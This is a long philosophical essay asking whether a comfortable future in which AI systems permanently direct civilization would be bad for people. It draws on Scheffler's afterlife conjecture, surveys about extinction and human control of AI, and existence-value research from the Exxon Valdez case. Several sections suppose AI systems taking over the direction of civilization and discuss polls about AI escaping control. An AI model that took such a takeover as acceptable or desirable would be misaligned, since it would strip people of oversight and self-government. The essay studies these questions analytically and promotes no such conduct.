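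In Woody Allen's comedy *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer has the same worry, and stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have a point if the end were due soon after his own natural death. Wolf, by contrast, thinks a nearer end would be disorienting at first, but that people should eventually "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping one another, according to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Scheffler suggests that people can't fit billions of years into their ordinary thinking about what matters. But he admits that he has no solution to the problem, in a reply quoted in Lerner's (2015) review of *Death and the Afterlife*.

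### How people ought to react

Frankfurt thought that producing a marvellous painting could satisfy an artist even if nobody would be alive to admire it more than thirty days after the artist's death. Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt alone with a quill and a scroll on an island that will sink soon after he dies. Frankfurt probably wouldn't write a response to Scheffler there, even if he still thought philosophy valuable. But the island deprives him of contemporaries as well as successors, and Altshuler concedes that Frankfurt could say he needs contemporaries rather than successors. People in an infertile world would have plenty of contemporaries until near the end.

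Timmerman gives an example that separates the two. A sculptor is carving a block of ice for a one-night exhibition. Nobody may photograph the sculpture, and it will melt by dawn. Halfway through carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the same sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so it is hard to see why the sculpture should now be worth less.

Timmerman argues that the end of humanity need not make most people's lives worse overall, provided they have many years left and society doesn't collapse. Most jobs serve people who already exist, and new kinds of work would appear, such as helping people cope with the news. Nobody would have to save resources for later generations. A researcher who gave up on curing cancer could instead fight extreme poverty, where one person can save hundreds of lives.

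Timmerman allows that people could reasonably lament the end of humanity, both because the world would contain far less good than they expected and because they had built their lives around things like having children. They would be like a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. The family go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than the one they planned, but they are still right to be sad about the Louvre.

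This limits what the dependence claim can show. Someone whose project loses its point is worse off in one respect, but she may find something just as good to do. It also suggests that dismay is poor evidence of harm, because people can have reason to lament an outcome that doesn't make them worse off.

The dismay might not reveal a wish about humanity. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, points out that people who think only experiences matter could be just as distressed, because they sympathize with the last generation, who would watch their friends die and their plans fail. They could also regret the good experiences that nobody would have. Cholbi adds that few people would want humanity to continue no matter how miserable its members were.

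### A conjecture without an experiment

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about how people would behave, and the evidence for it is a novel, a film and Scheffler's own sense of what is plausible. Lerner notes that Scheffler cites no psychological research. Hiller thinks that how much people value future generations is an empirical question, and that philosophers should work on it with social scientists.

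The novel isn't clear evidence, even as fiction. Hiller points out that society in James's book breaks down partly because people hoard goods, knowing that nobody younger will look after them in old age. Scheffler replies to this kind of objection by supposing that robots will care for the last generation. He finds it incredible that people could then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. He also considers whether the shock of disappointed expectations explains the despair, and answers that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both replies are only guesses, though reasonable ones.

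A realistic experiment would be hard to run, because researchers would have to convince people that humanity was about to end. Lerner suspects that many would keep hoping for a miracle. Researchers can ask people to imagine an infertile world, but the answers show only how people living in safety think they would react. Lerner suggests that this may be what Scheffler wants to know, since he is trying to clarify the values people have now. Such answers are enough for the preference claim, but they are weaker evidence for the attitudinal thesis, which is about what would actually happen to people's motivation. Scheffler also speaks mainly for people who don't expect a personal life after death, which leaves out a large part of the world.

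### If humanity continues without directing itself

In a variant of this case, AI systems permanently take over the direction of civilization thirty days after your death, and everyone then alive continues to fare well. What would you stop doing?

Putting AI systems in charge of civilization would probably do little to weaken people's reasons for continuing their projects. The cancer researcher's results could still help patients. Novelists would still have readers, children would grow up and have children of their own, and believers could keep up their religion. The researcher might give up if AI systems could do her work faster, but that problem would come from the systems' abilities and would arise even if humans stayed in charge.

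The comfortable future also seems to meet philosophers' conditions for a human future that could sustain people's values now. Johnston would be as demoralized by a future without worthwhile lives as by no future at all, and one of his examples is humanity as "fully pacified fodder for the hungry aliens". John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says that future people must share at least some of our values and must not live in misery. Scheffler allowed that things might be different if our successors' values were "irredeemably depraved". People in the comfortable future are neither miserable nor depraved, and they have friends, work and traditions.

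Only projects that aim at people deciding things for themselves lose their point. Someone reforming a prison system can be content if AI systems later run humane prisons, but someone drafting a constitution so that later generations can settle their own disputes can't be content if the disputes that matter will no longer be theirs to settle. The campaigner and the deep-sea scientist are in the same position. A teacher's work preparing pupils to govern their country also loses its point, because the pupils will never govern it.

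The history of the Crow people is a partial parallel. Plenty Coups, a Crow chief, said of the time after the buffalo went away that "nothing happened". In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear suggests that Plenty Coups may have meant this almost literally. In battle, a Crow warrior used to plant a stick in the ground to mark a line from which he would not retreat. The Crow survived the end of their old way of life, but nobody could perform that act any more. Similarly, people could one day still cast ballots without being able to use them to decide where civilization is heading. But the Crow had also lost most of their land and many of their people, so their despair can't show how people would feel if they had lost only their power to decide.

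Some of the people affected could find other projects, but not always the ones Timmerman recommends. The comfortable future has no extreme poverty to fight. A displaced campaigner would have to turn to art, scholarship, friendship or the affairs of her town. These may be enough for a good life, though they may not be much like what she wanted to do.

The extent of the loss also depends on why a human future gives meaning to people's lives. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that the meaning comes from people's attachment to that future, not their contribution to it. On a contribution view, people in the comfortable future could lack meaning if AI systems made their efforts unnecessary. On Metz's view, they could keep it as long as humanity survived and they cared about it. Their loss would depend on whether they were attached to humanity as such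 or to a humanity that runs its own affairs.

For most people, then, the dependence claim explains far more of why extinction is bad than of why losing control is bad. Their work, families and pleasures don't depend on who directs civilization. If the comfortable future is bad for them, it is because they want people to be in charge. Scheffler's cases can't show whether they want this, because humanity ends in both.

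## What people say about humanity's future and control over AI

The individualist's argument starts from the claim that people want humanity to flourish and direct itself. Psychologists have gathered evidence on whether people want humanity to flourish, mostly by asking about extinction and future generations. The best evidence on whether people want humanity to direct itself comes from the many opinion polls about AI, although pollsters wrote the questions for other purposes.

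### The final fifth

Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree, and for 35 years philosophers discussed the prediction without testing it.

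Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the question to about 2,500 people, mostly members of the British and American public. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who thinks the second is greater must be counting something besides deaths.

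Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its members but not from losing all of them. In a fourth, humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The table gives the share of each group that thought the final 20 percent made the greater difference, excluding those who ranked the outcomes in some other order.

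| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, but the reminder doubled the share who agreed with him, even though it contained nothing participants couldn't have worked out for themselves. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert (2019) suggests that people think first of the immediate deaths, and that their views may be unstable because few have given the question much thought.

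This makes the preferences hard to count, because it isn't clear which answer reflects what a person wants. Some desire theorists count only informed desires, so they would use the answer given after the reminder. But the largest shift came from a description of a future that nobody can guarantee.

It also isn't clear that the people who responded to the happy future wanted *humanity* to survive. They may have thought only that a great many happy lives would be a good thing, an explanation Knutzen calls Opportunity Cost. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse. But the happy-future version was also the only one to mention that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been reacting to that. It also didn't say who would be in charge, so a participant could have pictured the comfortable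 future and given the same answer.

The sterility version resembles the infertile world behind Scheffler's conjecture. Most participants thought it made more difference if four-fifths of humanity became sterile than if the remaining fifth then did too, although only the second change would end the human race. They were probably thinking of the people who would be unable to have children.

### Extinction among other priorities

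No independent team seems to have repeated the three-outcome experiment, and its data were collected before most people had used a chatbot. In the nearest follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. They found that 69 percent of 185 Americans in 2022, 70 percent of 143 Chinese participants in 2023, and 66 percent of 251 Americans in 2024 answered "bad". The 2019 study found 78 percent, but it offered only "bad" and "not bad", and the missing neutral option may explain the difference.

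Between 7 and 9 percent of respondents said that extinction would be good. An individualist who counts preferences has to count theirs too. If extinction is bad for the people who want humanity to continue, it is in one respect good for the people who want it to end. A holist doesn't have this problem, because on that view the loss doesn't depend on how many people want humanity to continue.

In the same research, how strong a preference appeared depended on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant would have spent 11 percent of global income on it, roughly what the world spends on health care. But when another sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education,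 homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

People might rank preventing extinction low because they think extinction is unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5 percent and said it would have to reach 30 percent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, researchers tried to lower that threshold by first asking some participants about a risk to a city of one million. The median threshold fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. Their priorities evidently didn't follow from the thresholds they had just stated.

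Participants also rated reasons why extinction would be bad, and most strongly endorsed that it would destroy all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. The first sounds like Knutzen's concern, and the second is about obligations to others. If these are people's real reasons, most people want humanity to survive for reasons other than their own benefit, and Barrett's rule would exclude their wishes.

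### How far ahead people look

People appear to care about generations far in the future. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked 499 Americans to place the present generation and the next fifty on a diagram of circles of moral concern, counting 25 years to a generation. The researchers recorded the point at which each person's concern fell to zero and stayed there. The average was 28 generations, or about 700 years.

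A second sample of 499 people guessed how many generations ahead the average American's concern would extend, and their average guess was 21. (The paper calls this an underestimate of 150 years, but seven generations make 175, the figure the researchers give in their 2026 summary for The Conversation.) The surveys also asked how many generations ahead society should look when making collective decisions. The average answer was 17 for society and 16 for elected officials making laws. People guessed that others would say 13 in both cases.

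The 700-year average probably describes few people. Answers could range only from 0 to 50, and their standard deviation was 21. An even spread would have given about 15, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. Many Americans seem to extend their concern through at least the next thousand years, while for many others it ends quite soon. The measure also counts even the faintest concern, because a generation is included until a person places it outside the circles altogether.

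A bigger difficulty for the individualist is that these questions are about the welfare of future *people*. In the comfortable future, those people are healthy, secure and content, so anyone who cares about them for their own sake has what she wanted.

Researchers can also increase this kind of concern. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports three studies with 8,775 participants, the last of them in five countries. Some participants imagined leading a committee that protects future generations. Others worked through a thought experiment, adapted from William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, about preventing harm to people at different times. Both exercises increased moral concern for distant generations. When participants had a fixed amount of concern to divide, they gave more to distant generations partly by giving less to members of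 their own groups.

In the first study the control group did no exercise, so some of the effect may come from participants giving the answer the exercise plainly invited. But if the effect is real, and a ruined future is bad because it frustrates present people's preferences, then the researchers made such a future slightly worse by giving people an online exercise. That is strange, though a consistent preference theorist can accept it.

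*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from outside the United States. It reports a survey of 3,619 people in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated twelve moral principles about future generations from 0 to 6. Respondents in all seven countries consistently supported principles about avoiding irreversible harm and keeping the world habitable. Support for principles about sharing benefits fairly between generations varied much more, and was lower in France and Japan.

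Respondents then considered three policies: higher taxes to limit climate change, higher taxes to reduce public debt, and bans on developing risky technologies such as AI. For each, they chose which of the principles a government could cite to persuade them. Many of those who answered "none" had rated the principles favourably a few minutes earlier, and their written comments often mentioned the taxes and bans themselves. Hiromitsu and colleagues also noticed that people tended to rate most of the principles as good. Respondents can agree that the world should survive without giving anything up, so their ratings are weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for it.

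### Keeping AI under human control

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, provides the most direct support for the self-direction part of the premise. About eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. NORC's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), reports that about as many people considered protecting workers important as considered human control important.

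People are especially reluctant to let AI decide what happens to individuals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. The sample was weighted to match the population but not drawn at random. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent would not allow AI any role.

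Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people more willing to let it make decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey, from before and after chatbots became popular. In the second wave, far fewer people wanted AI to make decisions with a human only able to intervene. The only exception was hiring, where the share rose from about 18 to 20 percent.

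None of this is quite the preference the individualist needs. Someone who wants a human to decide on her parole wants a say, or at least a human hearing, in something that affects her own life. In the comfortable future, people choose their own way of life but have lost influence over where civilization is going.

Other polls have no question about that influence either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a random-sample panel, the second of which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July. Across the two waves, respondents were asked how they expected AI to affect thirteen areas over ten years. They were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69 percent expected a bad effect, and most hopeful about medical research, where 57 percent expected a good one. The item closest to self-government was the effectiveness of government services, which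 might well improve if AI systems ran them.

The Future of Life Institute, which wants much tighter limits on advanced AI, and the AI Policy Institute, which lobbies for regulation, have also published surveys. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute reported that 72 percent of American voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. The AP-NORC result on pace was in the same direction. Campaigners can commission good polls, but they choose which questions to ask.

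The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, which accompanied a book by its co-founder Max Tegmark, is weaker evidence. The page reports the first 14,866 responses, all from people who chose to take part. Before asking whether they want superintelligent AI, the survey mentions worries that such machines "would end up controlling us" and might have different goals from ours, so somebody who answers no could be objecting to machines in control or only to machines with bad goals.

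### Worry about control and worry about harm

The same ambiguity affects nearly all the AI polls. "AI stays under human control" could mean that humans keep running civilization or, just as easily, that AI doesn't hurt anybody. Most people probably see no need to separate the two, because they expect an AI that escapes control to do damage.

Polls about extinction by AI measure fear of damage more directly, but their results vary a lot with the wording. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that only 41 percent were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race.

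Views on AI also vary with politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed from 45 percent. The Rutgers survey found that Democrats and Republicans had swapped places since late 2024 in their confidence that AI will act in the public interest. The swap may reflect which party holds the presidency more than anything AI systems have done.

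The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent worried more about humans, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents. The majority therefore see a greater danger in people who control AI, and some of them might feel safer if nobody could give such systems orders.

A question about medical scans in the March edition, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes closest in these polls to holding results constant. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults and asked what they would want to rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading scans. Eighty-one percent chose both, 14 percent the human alone and 3 percent the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees a lack of trust in these answers, but even people who care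 only about accuracy could sensibly choose both, since a second reader may catch what the first one missed. Only the 14 percent seem willing to accept less accurate readings to have a human do them, and some of them may not have believed that the AI was better.

Distrust may not be the whole explanation. In the Rutgers survey, 46 percent of respondents had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than 10 percent would give it the final say on any of the five decisions. So for each decision, more than a third of respondents had confidence in AI and still wouldn't let it decide alone. They may think AI is well-intentioned but makes mistakes, or they may think people should make some decisions no matter how well a machine would make them. Only the second view reflects the kind of preference the proposal needs.

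Experiments could separate these possibilities. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 3,594 people read about decisions on taxes, welfare or bail. Some read about human decision-making and others about AI, in versions that stressed either its benefits or problems such as dependence on it and the difficulty of contesting its decisions. They then said how much they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces make the decisions that affect their lives. These answers measure whether people feel a loss of control, but not whether they would mind losing it if they were sure of being governed well.

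Even a clear preference for human control might be weak. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The headline is unfair, because a voter can dread something and still think that rent is more urgent, or that no candidate will do anything about AI. Still, the result fits the earlier suspicion that nearly everyone is a spectator on this subject. On von Kriegstein's scale, telling a pollster that human control is very important shows almost no commitment.

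### A question that would settle it

No survey seems to have asked people to compare futures that are equally good for everyone and differ only in who directs civilization. Nor does anyone appear to have asked the public whether it would mind AI successors that ran civilization well. Schubert and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. Participants could rank these outcomes and then say which difference is greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C:

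- **A.** Humans direct civilization. Everyone lives a long, free and happy life.
- **B.** AI systems direct civilization, and humans can never take back control. Everyone lives an equally long, free and happy life.
- **C.** Humanity dies out painlessly.

If people accept the description, those who prefer A to B want human self-direction for some reason other than its effects on welfare. Many won't accept it, so the researchers should also ask how well people in B would really fare and analyze separately those who answer "just as well as in A". Another version could put in charge an unelected human council that nobody can remove. If participants disliked that as much as B, they would be objecting to rulers they can't remove rather than to machines.

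Researchers could measure the strength of the preference by making A gradually worse. For example, they could ask whether participants would still choose A if the people in it lived one year less than the people in B, or ten years less. Another version could let humans keep the solar system while AI systems took the rest of the universe. That would test Bentham's Bulldog's claim that people care little about what happens to most of the universe's resources.

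Two follow-up questions would connect the answers to the earlier arguments. The first is whether participants would still prefer A if everyone living under B were happy to leave things as they were, which would show whether their preference depends on what later people want. The second is for whose sake they prefer A.

Finally, some participants should get the choice in reverse, as De Brigard's students did with the experience machine. They would read that AI systems have directed civilization for two hundred years, that everyone is well, and that humans may now take back control. If people chose human rule when they already had it but declined it when they didn't, this would show a preference for keeping things as they are.

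## An oil spill and the price of places people never visit

People can tell a pollster that human control of AI is very important without giving anything up for it. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to find out what people would give up for things they will never use or see, mostly wild places, and governments have paid for such research when suing polluters. This research is much closer to what the individualist proposes than the enforcement of wills is, because it counts the wishes of spectators, while judges who enforce wills protect only people's wishes about what they owned.

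### Existence value

John Krutilla worked at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and early in his career he weighed the costs and benefits of dams. At first he treated the beauty of a wild river as outside economics. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967) he argued that losing that beauty was one of the costs of building a dam. Flooding a unique canyon takes it away from the people who value it, including those who will never go there. Krutilla wrote that keeping such places is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals".

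Existence value, also called passive-use value, is what people would pay for something to exist even though they will never use or see it. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* suggests that people may value a place this way because they want later generations to enjoy it, or simply because they feel responsible for looking after it.

Krutilla had in mind people who feel "acute distress" when a species dies out, and a hedonist can count that distress. But economists count what people would pay, whatever they would feel. If two people would each pay $30 to save a canyon, and only one of them would ever hear of its loss, both amounts go into the total. This method applies the unrestricted preference-satisfaction theory. Sumner, who thought the end of apartheid hadn't made him better off, would count as a beneficiary if he would have paid to bring it about.

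### Pricing the next spill

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could sue for their lost catch, but any loss to a family in Kansas with no plans to visit the Sound didn't show up in any price. That year a federal appeals court held, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive-use value too, and Alaska hired a team of economists and survey researchers to measure it.

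In *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992), Carson, Mitchell and colleagues described a choice to people and asked what they would pay. This method is called contingent valuation because the amounts are contingent on the choice described.

1. Interviewers visited 1,043 randomly chosen households around the United States, showed people maps and photographs of the Sound, and explained what the spill had done. They said that another spill like it was almost certain within ten years unless somebody acted.
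2. They described a way to prevent the damage. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and contain any oil it spilled.
3. They named a price, a single extra federal tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120. The researchers had assigned these amounts to households at random.
4. They asked how the person would vote if the plan cost that much. People who voted for it then voted again at a higher price, and people who voted against it voted again at a lower one.
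5. They asked for the person's reasons, checked what he or she had understood, and gave lukewarm supporters a chance to change their vote.
6. From all the votes, the researchers estimated what share of households would pay any given amount.

The table shows how people voted at the first price, according to Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

| First price | Voted for the plan | Next price for supporters | Next price for opponents |
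|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | $30 | $5 |
| $30 | 52% | $60 | $10 |
| $60 | 51% | $120 | $30 |
| $120 | 34% | $250 | $60 |

Several of the team's choices tended to keep the total down. Interviewers showed no pictures of oiled birds, said that the spill had not threatened any Alaskan bird species with extinction, and read out reasons for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money. The team counted "not sure" answers as no votes. It also asked what people would pay to prevent a spill. In theory, it should have asked how much they would accept to put up with one, because the Sound already belonged to the public. Economists expect that amount to be higher, but people find it implausible that anyone would pay them for such a loss.

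The median household would pay $31 (the 2003 article says $30). Multiplying $31 by the country's 90,838,000 English-speaking households gives $2.8 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. Half the people who heard a first price of $60 accepted it, and the first votes alone suggest a higher median of about $41. Carson and colleagues think the second votes lowered the median because a new price made some people suspicious. They may have thought the government would waste the extra money if the price went up, or that the ships would do a worse job if it went down.

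The team called $2.8 billion a lower bound, partly because it had used the median. The median is the highest tax that half of households would have voted for, so it suits the respect version of the individualist's argument, which holds that people are entitled to a say. The welfare version requires the mean, because it adds up what everyone loses, including the few who care intensely. Using the mean, Carson and colleagues get a total of at least $4.87 billion, or $7.19 billion if they make a further assumption about how the amounts are distributed. The mean is hard to estimate because interviewers never named a price above $250, and almost 9 percent of people would have paid more than that.

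Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion it had spent responding to the spill and repairing the damage. The Coast Guard then introduced escorts much like the ones in the survey. When a tanker later had steering trouble about 100 feet from the rocks, its escort pushed it clear.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had expected Alaska to use contingent valuation and had hired its own economists to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) describe their best-known experiment in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They chose a less emotional subject than the spill, the migratory birds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Shoppers at two malls answered a questionnaire about the most they would pay to prevent these deaths. Some read that a plan would save 2,000 birds,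 some 20,000 and some 200,000. The researchers discarded 29 percent of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because people gave no number or objected to the question. In the rest, the average amount people said they would pay was essentially the same for all three numbers of birds.

Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment compared a plan for dealing with small oil spills with a plan for dealing with spills of every size, and produced similar results. Economists call this pattern insensitivity to scope, because the amount people would pay hardly changes with the amount of good it would do. It makes the value of a single bird arbitrary. If a household would pay $30 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000, each bird is worth a hundred times as much in the first case.

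Some critics attribute the pattern to a "warm glow", the feeling of having done something good. They think people pay for this feeling, which is much the same for a small good deed as for a large one. This would weaken the individualist's case. The feeling is a real benefit, but people get it when they agree to pay and would have it even if every bird died, so their payments would be poor evidence of a preference that only the birds' survival could satisfy.

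The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the rules for assessing future spills, so it asked a panel of six experts whether such surveys were reliable enough to use. The field was small, and some of the six already had links to one side. Robert Solow, who chaired the panel with Kenneth Arrow, had advised Alaska's team, as had another member, Howard Schuman. Arrow had discussed the economic issues with Exxon's researchers. Two other experts had switched sides. Kevin Boyle, whom government lawyers had hired, went to work for Exxon, and Gardner Brown moved from Exxon's side to the government's.

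Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, set out a long list of rules. Researchers should:

- draw a random sample and interview people, preferably face to face;
- ask them to vote on a plan at a stated price, since people rarely have to put their own price on a public good;
- remind them what else they could do with the money, and of similar places that remain undamaged;
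- ask them why they voted as they did;
- when in doubt, choose the option that lowers the estimate.

The panel would also treat a survey as unreliable if the answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage. It concluded that surveys that met its conditions would produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

The panel accepted that people tend to overstate what they would pay. In one Montana experiment, fewer people donated to keep water flowing in two rivers than said they would, although those who did donate gave about as much as others had promised. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the book by Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, in which the median overstatement was 35 percent. A court can discount for an error of that size, but insensitivity to scope is harder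 to correct because nobody knows which of the three groups of shoppers, if any, gave the right answer.

Defenders of contingent valuation have several replies. The bird questionnaires described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 percent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 percent, so people may have seen both numbers as equally tiny. People may also value each extra bird less than the last, but as Arrow and colleagues point out, it would be odd to value the first 2,000 birds quite highly and the next 198,000 at nothing. Perhaps people care only whether a species survives. That would explain why the number of birds made no difference, but then they should have offered nothing, since these species were not endangered.

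Carson and colleagues think that more careful surveys do better. In their own survey, people who expected worse damage from another spill were willing to pay more, and those who doubted that the escort ships would work were willing to pay less. They call this evidence suggestive. It isn't conclusive, because people who care most about the Sound may also be the most inclined to expect the worst.

In 2010 researchers still found it difficult to show that people's answers depended on the size of the plan. Boyle thinks the usual test is stricter than anything shoppers face, because each person sees only one size of plan and has nothing to compare it with. When people choose among several plans, they respond more to size, but they may also exaggerate more. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because researchers usually check only whether people would pay more for the larger plan. A large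 enough survey could pass even if people offered $30 for 2,000 birds and only $36 for 200,000.

### Counting one gain twice

The economist Alan Randall argued in the magazine Choices (1993) that economic theory gives good reasons to count passive-use value, and that critics' objections were entirely pragmatic, based only on the difficulty of measuring it. But there is also an objection in principle, which would apply even if everyone's answers were perfectly accurate.

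Suppose an operation would benefit Ann by 10 units. Her friend Ben wants her to get better, and we credit him with 5 units if she does. The operation then scores 15, although Ann is the only person whose health improves. With ten such friends, it scores 60. Carl needs a different operation that would benefit him by 40, but he has no friends. If the hospital can afford only one operation and chooses by adding up everyone's preferences, it will treat Ann. This is multiple counting, which gives one person's welfare extra weight because other people want that person to fare well.

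In *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness*, Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) treats such cases as a reason to add up happiness instead of preferences. If Ann's recovery makes Ben happier, his happiness is a further gain, but his wish that she recover for her own sake adds nothing beyond the good of her recovery itself.

Paul Milgrom, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on auctions, made the charge against existence value in "Is sympathy an economic value?". The chapter appeared in *Contingent valuation* (1993), a volume from a conference that Exxon had sponsored. The mistake is easiest to see when a plan has costs. Suppose a plan would give Ann something she values at $10 but raise her taxes by $12. Ben, asked only about the benefit, would pay $5 for her to have it. The plan looks worthwhile because its benefits seem to total $15, against $12 in costs. But Ann would be $2 worse off, and if Ben cares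 about her welfare, he shouldn't want that either. People sympathize with others' losses as well as their gains, so counting sympathy only for the gains can make a bad plan look good.

Someone who counts every desire, as Lukas does, could answer that nothing has been counted twice, because Ann benefits from recovering and Ben benefits from getting what he wanted. That is consistent, but it makes Ann's claim to treatment depend on how popular she is. Barrett's rule gives a better result, because Ben wants the recovery for Ann's sake and not his own.

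The charge of double counting doesn't apply to a wish that humanity direct itself. Suppose a hundred people would each have a welfare of 50 whether humans or AI systems directed civilization. Thirty of them also want humans to direct it, and we credit each of them with 2 units if humans do. Without this wish, both futures score 5,000. Counting it adds 60 units to the human-directed future, and none of those were in the original 5,000, because who runs civilization isn't anybody's welfare. Ben's wish was different because it was about Ann's welfare, which the total already included.

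Not everyone who wants human self-government wants it in this way. Some want it because they expect people to fare better under it, but that reason disappears in the comfortable future, where people fare just as well. Others may want it because most people do, and counting their wish would mean counting other people's preferences again, much as in Ben's case. Only those who want self-government for its own sake avoid this charge of double counting, although Ronald Dworkin's different objection to double counting may still apply to them.

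People usually want humanity to survive for several reasons, some of which concern things an analyst may already have counted. If someone dreads extinction because it would kill her neighbours, their own wish to live already covers that. If she wants future people to have happy lives, the analyst has already counted their happiness if the analysis includes future people, but not if it includes only people alive now, as government analyses often do. If she wants human progress not to be wasted, nothing else in the analysis covers her concern. Coleman and colleagues' participants strongly endorsed all three kinds of reason. A survey that produced a single figure for preventing extinction would therefore mix amounts that should be added to the analyst's total with amounts already included in it.

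### What people would pay for humanity

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this kind of reasoning to human extinction in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Longtermists, who consider improving the far future a moral priority, often argue for preventing extinction on the grounds that vast numbers of people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, already justifies spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They would also count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would give to improve humanity's long-term prospects apart from any benefit to themselves. This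 could justify funding, for example, refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilization.

Refuges largely avoid multiple counting. They would do little to protect most people now alive, so few people would pay for them out of concern for their neighbours. The argument also doesn't depend on the claim that people are worse off when humanity's prospects are poor. A democratic government may spend money on something because its citizens want it, which is close to the respect version.

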